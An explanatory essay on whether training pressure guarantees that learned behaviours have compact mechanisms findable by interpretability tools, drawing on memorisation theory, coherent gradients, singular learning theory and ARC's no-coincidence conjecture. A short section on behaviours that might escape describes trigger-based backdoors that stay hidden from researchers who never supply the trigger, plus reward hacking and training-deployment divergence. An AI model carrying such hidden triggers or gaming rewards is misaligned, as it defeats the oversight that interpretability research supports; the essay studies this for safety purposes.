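# Does training pressure guarantee that reinforced behaviours are regular enough to interpret?

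## The argument from training pressure to interpretability

A neural network is a computer program whose outputs depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and changing them little by little, over a great many examples, until the outputs are good. Developers can read every weight in the finished network and still not know how it produces its outputs. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out which internal computations produce which outputs. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, where developers want to find unwanted behaviours before they cause harm.

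One optimistic line of thought about the field's prospects starts from training itself. Training strengthens whatever reduces error or earns reward over many examples. Whatever a network has learned must therefore follow some pattern, and a good enough instrument can detect a pattern. Laid out in steps, the argument has four links:

1. Training strengthens only what helps across many episodes (an episode is one training example, or one attempt at a task).
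2. So the behaviour that a network learns is consistent.
3. So the mechanism behind the behaviour, meaning the internal computation that produces it, is compact.
4. So interpretability tools can find it.

This argument is a reconstruction. Different researchers make different parts of it, usually for their own purposes, and some attach conditions that the reconstruction leaves out.

### What training does

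Suppose a small language model, a network that predicts the next word or symbol of a text, is learning to close brackets. One training text contains "(see page 4", and the next symbol is a closing bracket. The model gives that symbol a probability of 0.20. The loss, a number that measures error, is the negative logarithm of this probability, here about 1.61. For each weight, the training program calculates the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss would change for a tiny increase in that weight. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After one such step, the probability might be 0.21 and the loss 1.56.

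Another text, with different words inside the brackets, leads to another step. Both texts push toward a weight change that helps with brackets in general, while just one pushes toward a change that helps only after the words "see page 4". Training pressure is the sum of these pushes over all episodes.

Many models then go through reinforcement learning. Suppose the bracket model now writes short programs, and an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 if a program runs and 0 if it crashes. Training raises the probability of the choices in attempts that did better than expected and lowers it for the others. Programs with unclosed brackets crash, so the model learns to close brackets more often, even though the checker has no rule about brackets.

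"Behaviour" needs a definition too. In *BXRL*, a paper on explaining the results of reinforcement learning, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) define it as a pattern of actions across many episodes. They imagine a music recommender that works well, except that it answers one query in ten with the same song, *The Final Countdown*. No single recommendation needs explaining, because the song is fine, but its frequency is odd. Such a pattern consists of actions that the system tends to choose, comes in degrees and has a limited scope, such as a certain set of situations. They express a behaviour as a function m that takes a policy π (the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation) and returns a number m(π), which is higher the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour. For the bracket model, m could be the average probability of a closing bracket over a fixed set of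 texts that need one.

### What the tools look for

The model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between input and output. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is one of these numbers. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. Suppose a layer has three neurons, whose average activations are (0.9, 0.2, 0.7) when a bracket is open and (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) when none is. The difference, (0.8, 0, 0.6), is the direction for "a bracket is open", a mixture of only the first and third neurons.

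A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a property chosen in advance. The averaging described above gives a crude probe, and *The Story So Far*, a guide to interpretability methods on the blog Astral Codex Ten, introduces probes in a similar way, using three neurons and the concept of cats. The bracket probe scores a new text by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding up the results. A typical text with an open bracket scores 1.14 and a typical text without one scores 0.14, so a threshold of 0.64 separates them. A working probe shows only that the information is present. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set two further conditions for saying that activations represent a property. Removing the information must make the model worse at its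 task, and inserting it where it does not belong must cause predictable errors.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require someone to name the property first. Researchers train this second network to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which might contain perhaps fifty directions for the three neurons. They then read the texts in which a dictionary entry is active and label the entry, for example as "inside brackets".

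Labelling each neuron is not always enough, because a neuron can be polysemantic, responding to several apparently unrelated things, such as open brackets and French verbs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. This explanation is disputed, and Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern models are readable as they stand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder to build a dictionary of features is committed to the theory that features are active only sparsely and lie along straight directions. The dictionary may miss any feature for which this is false.

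Model diffing compares a trained model's internals with those of the model it came from. Comparing the model before and after the programming exercise could show whether reinforcement learning created a new mechanism for brackets or only gave more weight to an existing direction.

### Consistent, compact, findable

"Regular" covers three properties, and the argument needs all of them. A behaviour is consistent if the same kind of input reliably leads to the same kind of output. A mechanism is compact if its description is much shorter than a list of its inputs with their outputs. It is findable by a given tool if that tool detects it with the data and effort available. A mechanism that no probe detects today may be easy to find with next year's methods.

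A lookup table can be consistent without being compact. For example, a table might pair each of the 1,000 codes from 000 to 999 with one of eight colours at random. Code 417 would give the same colour every time, but no rule would shorten the table. Each entry takes three bits, so a full description takes about 3,000 bits. If the colours instead followed the remainder of the code on division by eight, a one-line rule could replace the table.

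A program can be compact without being readable. Suppose a ten-line program is encrypted and packaged with a small loader that decrypts and runs it once the user supplies the key. The package is still short and does exactly what the original did, but a reader without the key sees noise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who equate structure with compressibility, give a milder example: a zip file is shorter than the original data but not obviously easier to understand. Something can also be findable without being compact, since anyone can read the table of colours row by row.

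### The case for each link

One of these properties can be present without another, so each step of the chain needs its own support. A good source for the claim about what training strengthens is *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Mallen and Shlegeris (2025). They imagine an AI with a circuit, a part of the network, that makes it more likely to grab trash when trash is near. If grabbing trash leads to high reward, reinforcement learning increases the circuit's influence. They make a similar point about language models. Training on a text pushes a model towards the words of that text and towards general heuristics that would have predicted them. The heuristics receive more updating overall because they apply more widely.

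That claim is comparative. The word "only" makes the chain's claim much stronger, and the bracket model suggests that it is too strong. Training does push the model slightly towards closing a bracket after "see page 4", and this push may not stay small relative to the push from ordinary brackets. With this kind of loss, the push from an example shrinks as the probability of the right answer approaches 1. Once the model closes nearly every ordinary bracket, much of the remaining pressure comes from cases that the general rule gets wrong.

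Consistency across the training episodes seems to follow easily, because a computation that many episodes reinforce will be at work in all of them and produce similar outputs. Part of this is true by definition for Rachum and colleagues, who don't count an output that never recurs as a behaviour. But no definition can guarantee that the pattern continues outside the training episodes. A follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that identical behaviour in training can be followed by radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it.

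On compactness, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that deep learning reaches low loss by compressing the data in effect, and that one useful way to compress data is to learn the process that generated it. They take a precise version of the idea from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, neural networks among them, in which many settings of the weights can do the same job. The theory mostly leaves gradient steps aside. It asks how much probability Bayesian inference gives to each region of possible weights after n examples. Up to smaller terms, the region around a solution gets more probability the lower this sum is:

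n × loss + λ × log n

Here "loss" is the solution's average loss per example, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is. If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower λ is favoured, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) uses to steer what forms inside a network by changing its training data. If their losses differ, the outcome also depends on the amount of data. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 20, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 50. After 1,000 examples the sums are about 248 and 445, so the simple solution is favoured because its sum is lower. After 100,000 examples they are about 11,230 and 10,576, and the complex one is favoured. The preference for compactness is therefore real, but enough data can outweigh it wherever the extra detail lowers the loss.

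Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that gradient training does not necessarily end at the weights that Bayesian inference favours. They also expect learned programs to behave often like ensembles of partial programs and heuristics rather than compact rules. Their paper comes closest to covering the whole chain, since it traces structure in the data to structure in the model and then to behaviour on new inputs. But they warn that two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways, so they call for a much better understanding of the intermediate steps.

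Ayonrinde and Jaburi explicitly defend the last link with what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They argue that without this principle, mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for step-by-step causal explanations, is intractable. They may well be right, but a field's need for a principle is not evidence that the principle is true. The principle also covers only networks that generalise, and they grant that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics. Even if people could understand an algorithm once someone showed it to them, existing tools may not be able to extract it.

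### Behaviours that might escape

Suppose one training text contains a stranger's phone number, and the model later recites it. Learning the number lowered the loss on that one example and no other. Such rare behaviour is the most direct test of the claim that training strengthens only what helps across many episodes. The model has memorised the number, which means it has fitted a particular example in a way that follows from no rule shared with others. Memorisation has many opportunities to occur in the long tail of a data set, which consists of the many kinds of example that each appear only once or a few times. A large store of memorised items would also look more like the table of colours than like a rule, which calls compactness into question too.

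Triggered behaviour appears only when the input contains a specific trigger. The bracket model might close every bracket except in texts that mention a certain date. If somebody plants the trigger on purpose, the result is a backdoor. Most of the chain can hold here, since the behaviour may be perfectly consistent given the trigger, and its mechanism may be tiny. The step to findability is doubtful, because a researcher who never supplies the trigger may never see the mechanism at work. Mallen and Shlegeris observe that a motivation confined to some contexts has to be compatible with reward only in those contexts, so many more motivations are possible.

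Other behaviour is incidental, reinforced because it accompanies something useful. For example, programs that run may happen to contain cheerful comments more often than programs that crash. Reinforcement learning will then tend to make cheerful comments more common, even though they don't help. This tests the word "helps" in the first link of the argument, because reward can strengthen whatever accompanies success. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An incidental trait may be as consistent and compact as any other, but a researcher who works from a list of what the reward was meant to encourage will not think to look for it.

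A model also gives responses that no episode trained, such as its output when given gibberish or a symbol that hardly ever occurred in training. No pressure shaped these responses directly, so we can't infer from training that they are consistent. Reinforcement learning can also miss behaviour that it would have rewarded. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without certain reward hacks, ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, because the models never happened to try them.

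### What different kinds of evidence can settle

A theorem can settle whether something is possible, but only under its assumptions, which often describe an idealised learner. Toy networks are small enough for the experimenter to know every rule and exception in the data and check what became of each, but they differ somewhat from the models people use. Measurements inside full-sized language models avoid that problem, but they depend on the texts researchers feed in. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) raised this point about recent work on readable neurons in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, and suggested trying the methods on gibberish, malicious prompts and glitch tokens, which are odd symbols that can trigger strange outputs.

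Researchers can deliberately train a model to have a known behaviour, creating what is called a model organism, and count how often a tool misses that behaviour. However, a behaviour trained in over a few hours may be easier or harder to detect than one that developed over months of ordinary training. Experiments on untargeted traits can establish cause by changing the reward and measuring the trait, provided that somebody thought to measure it. Strange behaviour in released models can be found without anyone deciding in advance what to measure, and it is certainly not an artefact of the laboratory. But users find it by chance, so it can prove that a kind of behaviour exists but gives little evidence of how much goes unnoticed.

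## Learning theory on shared patterns and exceptions

Learning theory gives good reasons to believe something close to the first two steps of the argument, that training strengthens what helps across many episodes and that this produces consistent behaviour. It also explains why networks go on to learn exceptions. One theorem implies that an accurate model sometimes has to store examples it saw only once.

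### How averaging favours shared patterns

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, ask why networks that could memorise their training data usually learn something more general. Their answer, the theory of coherent gradients, is based on the fact that a training step follows the average of many examples' gradients.

Suppose 1,000 texts each need a closing bracket, and each text's gradient has two parts, both of length 1. The shared part is the weight change that helps with brackets in general, and the text-specific part is the change that helps only after that text's exact words. Suppose also that each text-specific part is orthogonal to the shared part and to all the other text-specific parts, so a small move along it affects no other text. The shared parts all point the same way, so their average has length 1. Each text-specific part occurs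 in only one of the 1,000 gradients, so averaging shrinks it to 1/1,000. The next training step therefore moves the weights 1,000 times as far along the shared direction as along any text-specific one.

Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate this with a model that multiplies each of six inputs by a weight and adds up the results. They train it on four examples. In their "real" data set, the sixth input always equals the right answer, which is 1 or −1. Each example also has one input of its own that equals the answer and is zero in all the other examples. Starting from zero, the shared weight grows four times as fast as each private weight, so training ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared input and 0.2 on each private one. For a fifth example, which was not used in training, the model predicts −0.8 when the answer is −1. In the "random" data set, the sixth input is always zero. The model still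 fits the training examples by putting a weight of 1 on each private input, but its prediction for the fifth example is 0.

A second layer makes the advantage much larger. If the effective weight on each input is the product of two weights, one per layer, each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so growth compounds. When all the weights start at 0.01, the shared input ends up with an effective weight of about 0.999 and each private input with about 0.001. In a related model, where one hidden neuron receives the shared input and another does not, the first neuron comes to dominate from most starting points. But if the second has a large enough head start, it stays ahead and the model does badly on new data.

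Stability links shared patterns to consistent behaviour. If 1,000 texts support a weight change, leaving out any one of them would make almost no difference to it, so the change should also help with a text outside the training set. A change that only one text supports would disappear if that text were left out, so there is no reason to expect it to help with others.

### Why exceptions come late

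Averaging gradients over many texts slows the changes that only one text needs, but doesn't stop them. Suppose one of the 1,000 texts contains a sad face, typed as a colon and an opening bracket, with no closing bracket after it. At first the other 999 texts dominate the average gradient. Once the model reliably closes their brackets, their gradients fade and nearly all the remaining push comes from the exception. This push is weak because it is still divided by 1,000, but it points the same way at every step. Any change that made the model worse at ordinary brackets would bring back the other texts' gradients, so the weights move in a direction that affects only the exception. With a squared error and steps that each remove 10% of the shared error, halving the shared error takes about 7 steps and halving the exception's takes about 7,000.

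Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), gave every training image a random label, which destroyed any relationship between images and labels. They then trained standard networks without changing the training settings. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but their error on new images was around 90%, about what guessing would give. The result was similar on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, cites an ImageNet error of 9% on the training images and 99.9% on new ones.

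*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses one possible reply, that a network may be able to express far more functions than its training procedure can reach. This distinction between nominal and effective capacity is sound, but it does not justify the word "only" in the first link, because the ordinary training procedure reached the memorised solution in the random-label experiment.

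### Measuring how much examples help one another

To test the theory on real networks, Chatterjee and Zielinski defined a measure of coherence for a sample of m examples:

coherence = m × (squared length of the average gradient) / (average squared length of the gradients)

The result is roughly the number of examples that an average example helps at a given step, including itself. For the 1,000 bracket texts it is about 500, because each text helps itself fully and each of the other 999 half as much. If the examples have nothing in common, it is 1.

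Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet and then on a version in which random noise replaced the pictures. The network fitted both. In a sample of 50,000 real images, coherence rose from about 1 to a peak of about 40 early in training, stayed around 20 while the loss was falling and returned to about 1 at the end. On noise it usually stayed below 5. The contrast supports the theory, but a coherence of 20 is small for this sample. It means that the average image helped about 20 images, when its own class contained about 50. They also derive a bound that connects coherence to performance on new data, and call it "extremely loose", partly because coherence on real data is so far from its maximum.

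In another network, AlexNet, coherence on noise climbed to 40, although the peak on real images was more than twice as high. The gradients in the first layer were almost entirely specific to individual examples, while those in later layers were similar across examples. High overall coherence therefore doesn't rule out memorisation, because a network can memorise in a single layer.

An intervention provides stronger evidence. Chatterjee and Zielinski replaced the average gradient with the median, taken for each weight over three small batches, so a gradient present in only one batch had little effect. On a version of ImageNet in which half the training images were noise, a model trained normally learned both halves, but a model trained with the median learned the real images and almost none of the noise. When all the images were noise, the median-trained model learned nothing. So gradients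 specific to single examples cause this kind of memorisation, and a different update rule can prevent much of it. Standard training uses the average, which shrinks such gradients but doesn't remove them.

The same paper also reports that how hard an image is to learn depends on the rest of the training data. Images that a network reliably learns early had higher coherence than images it learns late. But when networks were trained on a single image at a time, the "easy" images took no fewer steps than the "hard" ones. An image is easy to learn because many other images push the weights in a similar direction.

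### Strong, frequent and simple patterns first

Researchers often say that networks have a simplicity bias, meaning that training finds simple functions before complex ones. The clearest mathematics comes from deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In these networks, the relationship between inputs and outputs splits into separate patterns, which the network learns one at a time, strongest first. Small initial weights, more layers, noisier batches and a penalty on large weights all strengthen the effect. The exact solutions assume infinitely small training steps, simplified data and carefully chosen starting weights. For ordinary networks, Simon and colleagues say only that simpler functions are "often" learned first.

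"Simple" also has a technical meaning here. The strongest pattern is the one that accounts for most of the relationship between inputs and outputs, and it need not match any human concept. Chatterjee and Zielinski doubt that networks progress through functions in order of complexity. If they did, hard images should lie close to the boundaries between classes, and easy images should be very easy to classify for a network trained only on hard ones. But such a network got 17% of easy images right, compared with 71% for a network trained on other easy images. On their account, the learned function becomes more complicated during training simply because the network fits more examples, beginning with those that have the most in common.

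A network may learn a pattern without building a new mechanism for it. Simon and colleagues describe a "lazy" regime in very wide networks with certain initial scales, where the weights and internal features hardly change, but many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. They cite evidence that fine-tuning language models (training them further on a narrower set of examples) happens close to this regime. This matters for the third link because a consistent new behaviour could then come from slight adjustments throughout the network.

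*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, called quanta, and that the network learns the most frequently used quanta first. If the frequencies follow a power law, with a few common skills and a very long list of rare ones, the theory reproduces the smooth decline in loss that developers see as they add parameters and data. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this on toy data sets. They then used gradients to sort a language model's predictions into skills and tentatively found that the frequencies roughly followed the expected power law.

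Under this model, the list of rare skills is very long. If the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k^1.1, the loss from all the skills not yet learned falls in proportion to n^−0.1, where n is the number learned. To halve that loss, the network has to learn 2^10, or 1,024, times as many skills. Each skill might have a compact mechanism, but explaining the whole network would mean describing a huge number of them.

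The order in which networks learn skills is also less certain than the basic model suggests. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes it as an order of usefulness, so a rare skill could come early if it reduces loss a lot each time it is used. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the quanta model assumes learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, and that it usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. A rival "domino" model, in which skills tend to be learned in sequence, seems to fit published results better on this point, although it fails elsewhere. Broad training may also supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill, as *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) notes in a survey of such accounts. Frequency in the data is therefore at best a rough guide to what a network has learned by a given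 point in training.

A network may also need a minimum number of examples to learn a skill. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) assumes that a network can learn a skill only if the data set contains enough distinct text that uses it, and that repeating the same text creates no new rare skills. If a skill takes 100 examples to learn and occurs once per million words, the data set has to contain about 100 million words. With less text, the network can still memorise the few examples it has, so repetition may leave it with separate memorised answers instead of the rule it would have learned from more data.

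Singular learning theory gives a different reason to expect a similar preference for structure. It measures a solution's complexity by the local learning coefficient λ, which describes how fast the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the tolerance on loss, ε, is tightened. The volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that, in a simple case, λ is half the number of parameters that affect the function. A solution that depends on 4 parameters then has a λ of 2, and one that depends on 10 has a λ of 5. With a tolerance of 0.01, their volumes are proportional to 10^−4 and 10^−10, so the solution that depends on fewer parameters occupies about a million times as much volume.

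Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the theory to support the broader claim that "deeper" patterns in the data lead to correspondingly deeper structures in the network. They cite studies in which small language models first learned which word tends to follow which, then longer sequences, and later how to continue a repeated passage or match nested brackets. This order fits the claim, but the coherence and frequency accounts also predict it.

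Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the theory's standard results assume a minimum of the loss and unlimited data, whereas developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum. They also note that the spare parameters that make a solution easy to reach play no part in its computation and can hide its structure from anyone who reads the weights. The bias towards simple solutions can therefore make those solutions harder to find, which the optimistic argument does not take into account.

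### When accuracy requires memorisation

So far memorisation has looked like a by-product of training for too long. Feldman argues that it is often the price of accuracy. He models data as a mixture of many kinds of example, such as one species of bird seen from one angle, with a long tail of rare kinds. For a given training example, he measures memorisation as a difference between two probabilities:

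memorisation = P(right label after training with the example) − P(right label after training without it)

A value near 1 means that the model gets the label right only because it saw that very example.

Now consider a kind that appears once among n training examples. If its true frequency is around 1 in n, it will probably turn up again, and storing its label will pay off. If it is far rarer, storing the label is practically useless. A single appearance does not reveal which is the case, so a learner that wants the useful labels has to store the useless ones too. Feldman's theorem puts a number on the cost of refusing:

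expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the frequency that a kind can be expected to have, given that it appeared exactly once in training.

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed for wartime codebreaking, shows how much accuracy a model can lose this way. Suppose that 5,000 kinds of example each appear exactly twice among 100,000 training examples, making up 10,000 of them. Any example could equally well have come last, so the chance that the last one belongs to a kind with exactly one earlier example is 10,000 / 100,000, or 10%. The next example should have about the same chance of belonging to a kind that has appeared once, so those kinds make up about 10% of future cases. If there are ten equally likely labels, a model that guesses on all these cases gets nine in ten of them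 wrong. Its error is then about 9 percentage points higher than that of a model that stored each label and applied it to the whole kind.

Feldman works through a similar case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds. The frequencies of the kinds follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. With ten classes, the optimal error is about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

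The theorem requires enough kinds with frequencies around 1 in n. If all kinds are either common or vanishingly rare, ignoring the once-seen examples barely increases error, however many there are. The rest of the data must also not already reveal the label of a once-seen example, and storing one example must improve predictions for others of its kind, a property that Feldman calls coupling. He proves that coupling holds for certain linear classifiers and thinks it likely for deep networks. Even if some examples are mislabelled, a learner should still store the label on a once-seen example, provided that this label is more likely to be right than any other.

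Feldman's result is about what a learner must get right to be accurate. It doesn't establish how a network stores the answers or whether anyone could find them inside it.

### Memorisation in trained image networks

Measuring memorisation directly would mean retraining a network without each example in turn. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated it with less computation by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and comparing those trained on a given image with those that were not.

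About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, but if memorised images were just noise, removing them should have done less harm than removing random ones.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for the pairs that the theory predicts, in which one memorised training image makes the network more accurate on one particular test image. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set). Of those test images, 1,298 depended on a single training image. In most pairs the two images looked alike. The strongest effects almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are accidents of how people collected the data. More than 80% of the pairs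 had weaker effects, and most of those were not from the same series.

The effect on accuracy was clearest for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When Feldman and Zhang removed the influential training images, accuracy on the test images that depended on them fell from 72% to 45%, which explained nearly all of the loss in overall accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little variety and many examples per class, they found only 35 pairs of influential training images and dependent test images, as the theory would suggest for data with a short tail.

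However, ImageNet has far more memorised images than pairs. A test set of 50,000 images is too small to contain a partner for every useful memorised image, so the experiment can't show how many of the unpaired ones were useful to memorise. It confirms that some memorisation improves accuracy, but whether most of it does is still an open question.

Feldman and Zhang also tested where a network keeps what it memorises. They took a network already trained on CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images counted as memorised by this test, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already placed the unusual images close to others of their class, so the exceptions were not stored in a separate table at the end of the network.

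There is less evidence beyond images. Zheng and Jiang were the first to test the theory empirically on language tasks, in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts their results as support. The survey also warns that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, suggesting that a model can combine memorised rare examples to handle new cases. If so, general rules and stored exceptions may be hard to separate inside a network, because the rules would draw on the exceptions.

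### What training pressure filters out

Training is good at removing changes that help one example and harm many. The text with the sad face cannot stop the model from closing brackets in general, because training on the 999 other texts counteracts that change. It can still change the model along a direction that none of the other texts uses. Rarity makes an exception slow to learn, but only conflict with other examples keeps it out permanently, unless the developers add some further restraint.

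Weight decay, which constantly pulls every weight towards zero, is a common restraint of this sort. Suppose that fitting the shared pattern and fitting one exception each require a weight of 1, that the error is squared, and that the pull is 0.01 times the weight. The weight for the shared pattern settles at about 0.99, because all 1,000 texts support it. The exception has a thousandth of that support, so its weight settles at about 0.09. With a pull of 0.0001 times the weight, the exception's weight reaches 0.91. Whether the model learns a one-off exception can therefore depend on a setting that developers usually choose for other reasons. It also depends on how long training lasts, since training may end before the model has learned an exception that needs thousands of steps.

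Developers could make the filter stricter, but Feldman's theorem implies that this would reduce accuracy on long-tailed data, and Feldman and Zhang expect most of the loss to fall on under-represented groups. Even a fairly strict filter permits a lot of memorisation. Feldman shows that average memorisation equals the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data. Chatterjee and Zielinski's median method rejected pure noise, but when they used it to train on ordinary ImageNet, the gap was still 43 percentage points, against 47 with the average. The model therefore still memorised real images at nearly the usual rate.

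The first link therefore needs a weaker wording. Training tends to strengthen a computation when it lowers the loss on some episodes by more in total than it raises it on others, so even a computation that helps once and harms nothing can be strengthened. The second link is better supported. A network that has memorised an example will usually give the same answer whenever that example appears again, and Feldman and Zhang's pairs show that the answer often extends to close lookalikes. The behaviour is consistent, but only over a region of inputs so small that a researcher might never sample it.

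## Theory on whether a trained behaviour must have a findable explanation

Learning theory describes which patterns training favours. It is less useful for assessing the last two steps of the argument, that a consistent behaviour has a compact mechanism and that tools can find that mechanism. Theorists have studied these steps by asking whether a very surprising regularity in a computation must have a short explanation, and how hard that explanation could be to find.

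### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect someone to be able to explain why. Eric Neyman presented a precise version for computer circuits in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC does mathematical research on AI safety, and part of its programme depends on this idea.

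The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that never turn two different inputs into the same output. A circuit C takes in 3n bits and puts out 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros leads to an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a verifier V, a program that reads a circuit together with an advice string and answers yes or no. V must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. It must also meet two conditions:

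- For every circuit with property P, some advice string of polynomial length makes V answer yes.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V answer yes.

If n is 20, the circuit has 60 wires, and about a trillion inputs end in twenty zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each of these has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that also ends in twenty zeros, so about a million should. The chance that none does is roughly 1 in 10^455,000. Neyman suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n small gates, which allows fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of this size. So not even one of them should have property P by chance.

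Some circuits have property P anyway. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros always leads to an output that ends in ones, and the advice string only needs to state this. According to the conjecture, every circuit with property P has some feature that a short advice string can describe to V.

If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which roughly means that whenever no input meets some condition, a short proof can show that none does. ARC's researchers, like most complexity theorists, think this is false. In the 99% version, V only has to detect something that typical random circuits lack and that might produce property P, without establishing that the circuit has P. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits unchanged and scramble the rest. By the same kind of estimate, such a circuit has about a 37%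 chance of having property P, so V has to accept this structure even though most circuits with it lack the property. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, given one further assumption, the 99% version implies much stronger ones.

The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Neyman reports that randomly sampled small circuits with property P had very obvious structure, but this may not hold for large ones. ARC's researchers also proved a similar principle for graphs that contain far more triangles than chance would produce, but moved on because the setting was too simple to be interesting. In the discussion below the post, they acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. They also suspect that, if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it.

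### Why selection by training is not enough

A trained behaviour is no accident, because training selected it. That reason lies in the network's history, whereas the conjecture is about reasons within the computation. ARC connects the two by noting that a trained network has a far lower loss than a random one, and that such a surprising property should have a structural explanation.

One critic of the conjecture appealed to computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's idea that some computations have no shortcut. An arbitrary simple program may still be running after 15,000 steps, and often the only explanation is that someone ran it and saw that it was. Hilton, another ARC researcher, replied by counting how much selection went into the example. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of showing some pattern, about ten of them will show it by chance, and those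 ten need no explanation. A coincidence needs an explanation only when it is too unlikely for the amount of selection to account for it.

The same count applies to a network. Suppose its weights take up 10,000 bits, so there are at most 2^10,000 possible networks, and a random one has an even chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly. A network that answers 1,000 particular questions correctly could be a lucky one that training picked out. Luck can't explain a network that answers a million correctly, because a random network has only a 1 in 2^1,000,000 chance of doing so. Something must connect the questions to one another or to the way the network is built. The no-coincidence principle therefore applies most strongly to behaviour that covers far more cases than the network has room to store, and it gives no reason to expect a rule behind a single memorised phone number.

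To apply the conjecture to neural networks, theorists also need to know what a typical network with random weights does. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) study this question in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*.

Even if the conjecture holds for networks, a "short" explanation may be enormous. ARC expects the advice string to be about as long as the description of the circuit, so a network with a trillion weights might need an explanation with about a trillion numbers. That is much shorter than a table of every possible input and output, but nobody could read it. ARC intends it for other programs rather than people.

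### An explanation can exist and still be hard to find

An explanation might be short and easy to check but take too long to find, as a password can. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an early account of the center's plans, describes the search for explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there was no simple reason to think it tractable. The center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* adds that, in theory, two quite different mechanisms might be intractable to tell apart.

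*Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the Alignment Research Center's newer goal, which is to predict a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same amount of time would. The prediction has to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it is made without assuming that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, only the first ten affect its output, and it happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. A good explanation would show that only ten bits matter, but it would not explain the 49%, which has no deeper reason. The predictor would find that figure by checking all 1,024 settings.

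This principle also guarantees only that an explanation exists, so ARC has a second version in which a program builds the explanation while the network trains. The program is given the same random choices as the training procedure and is allowed about as much time. ARC is in effect conjecturing that such a program can explain whatever gradient descent can produce.

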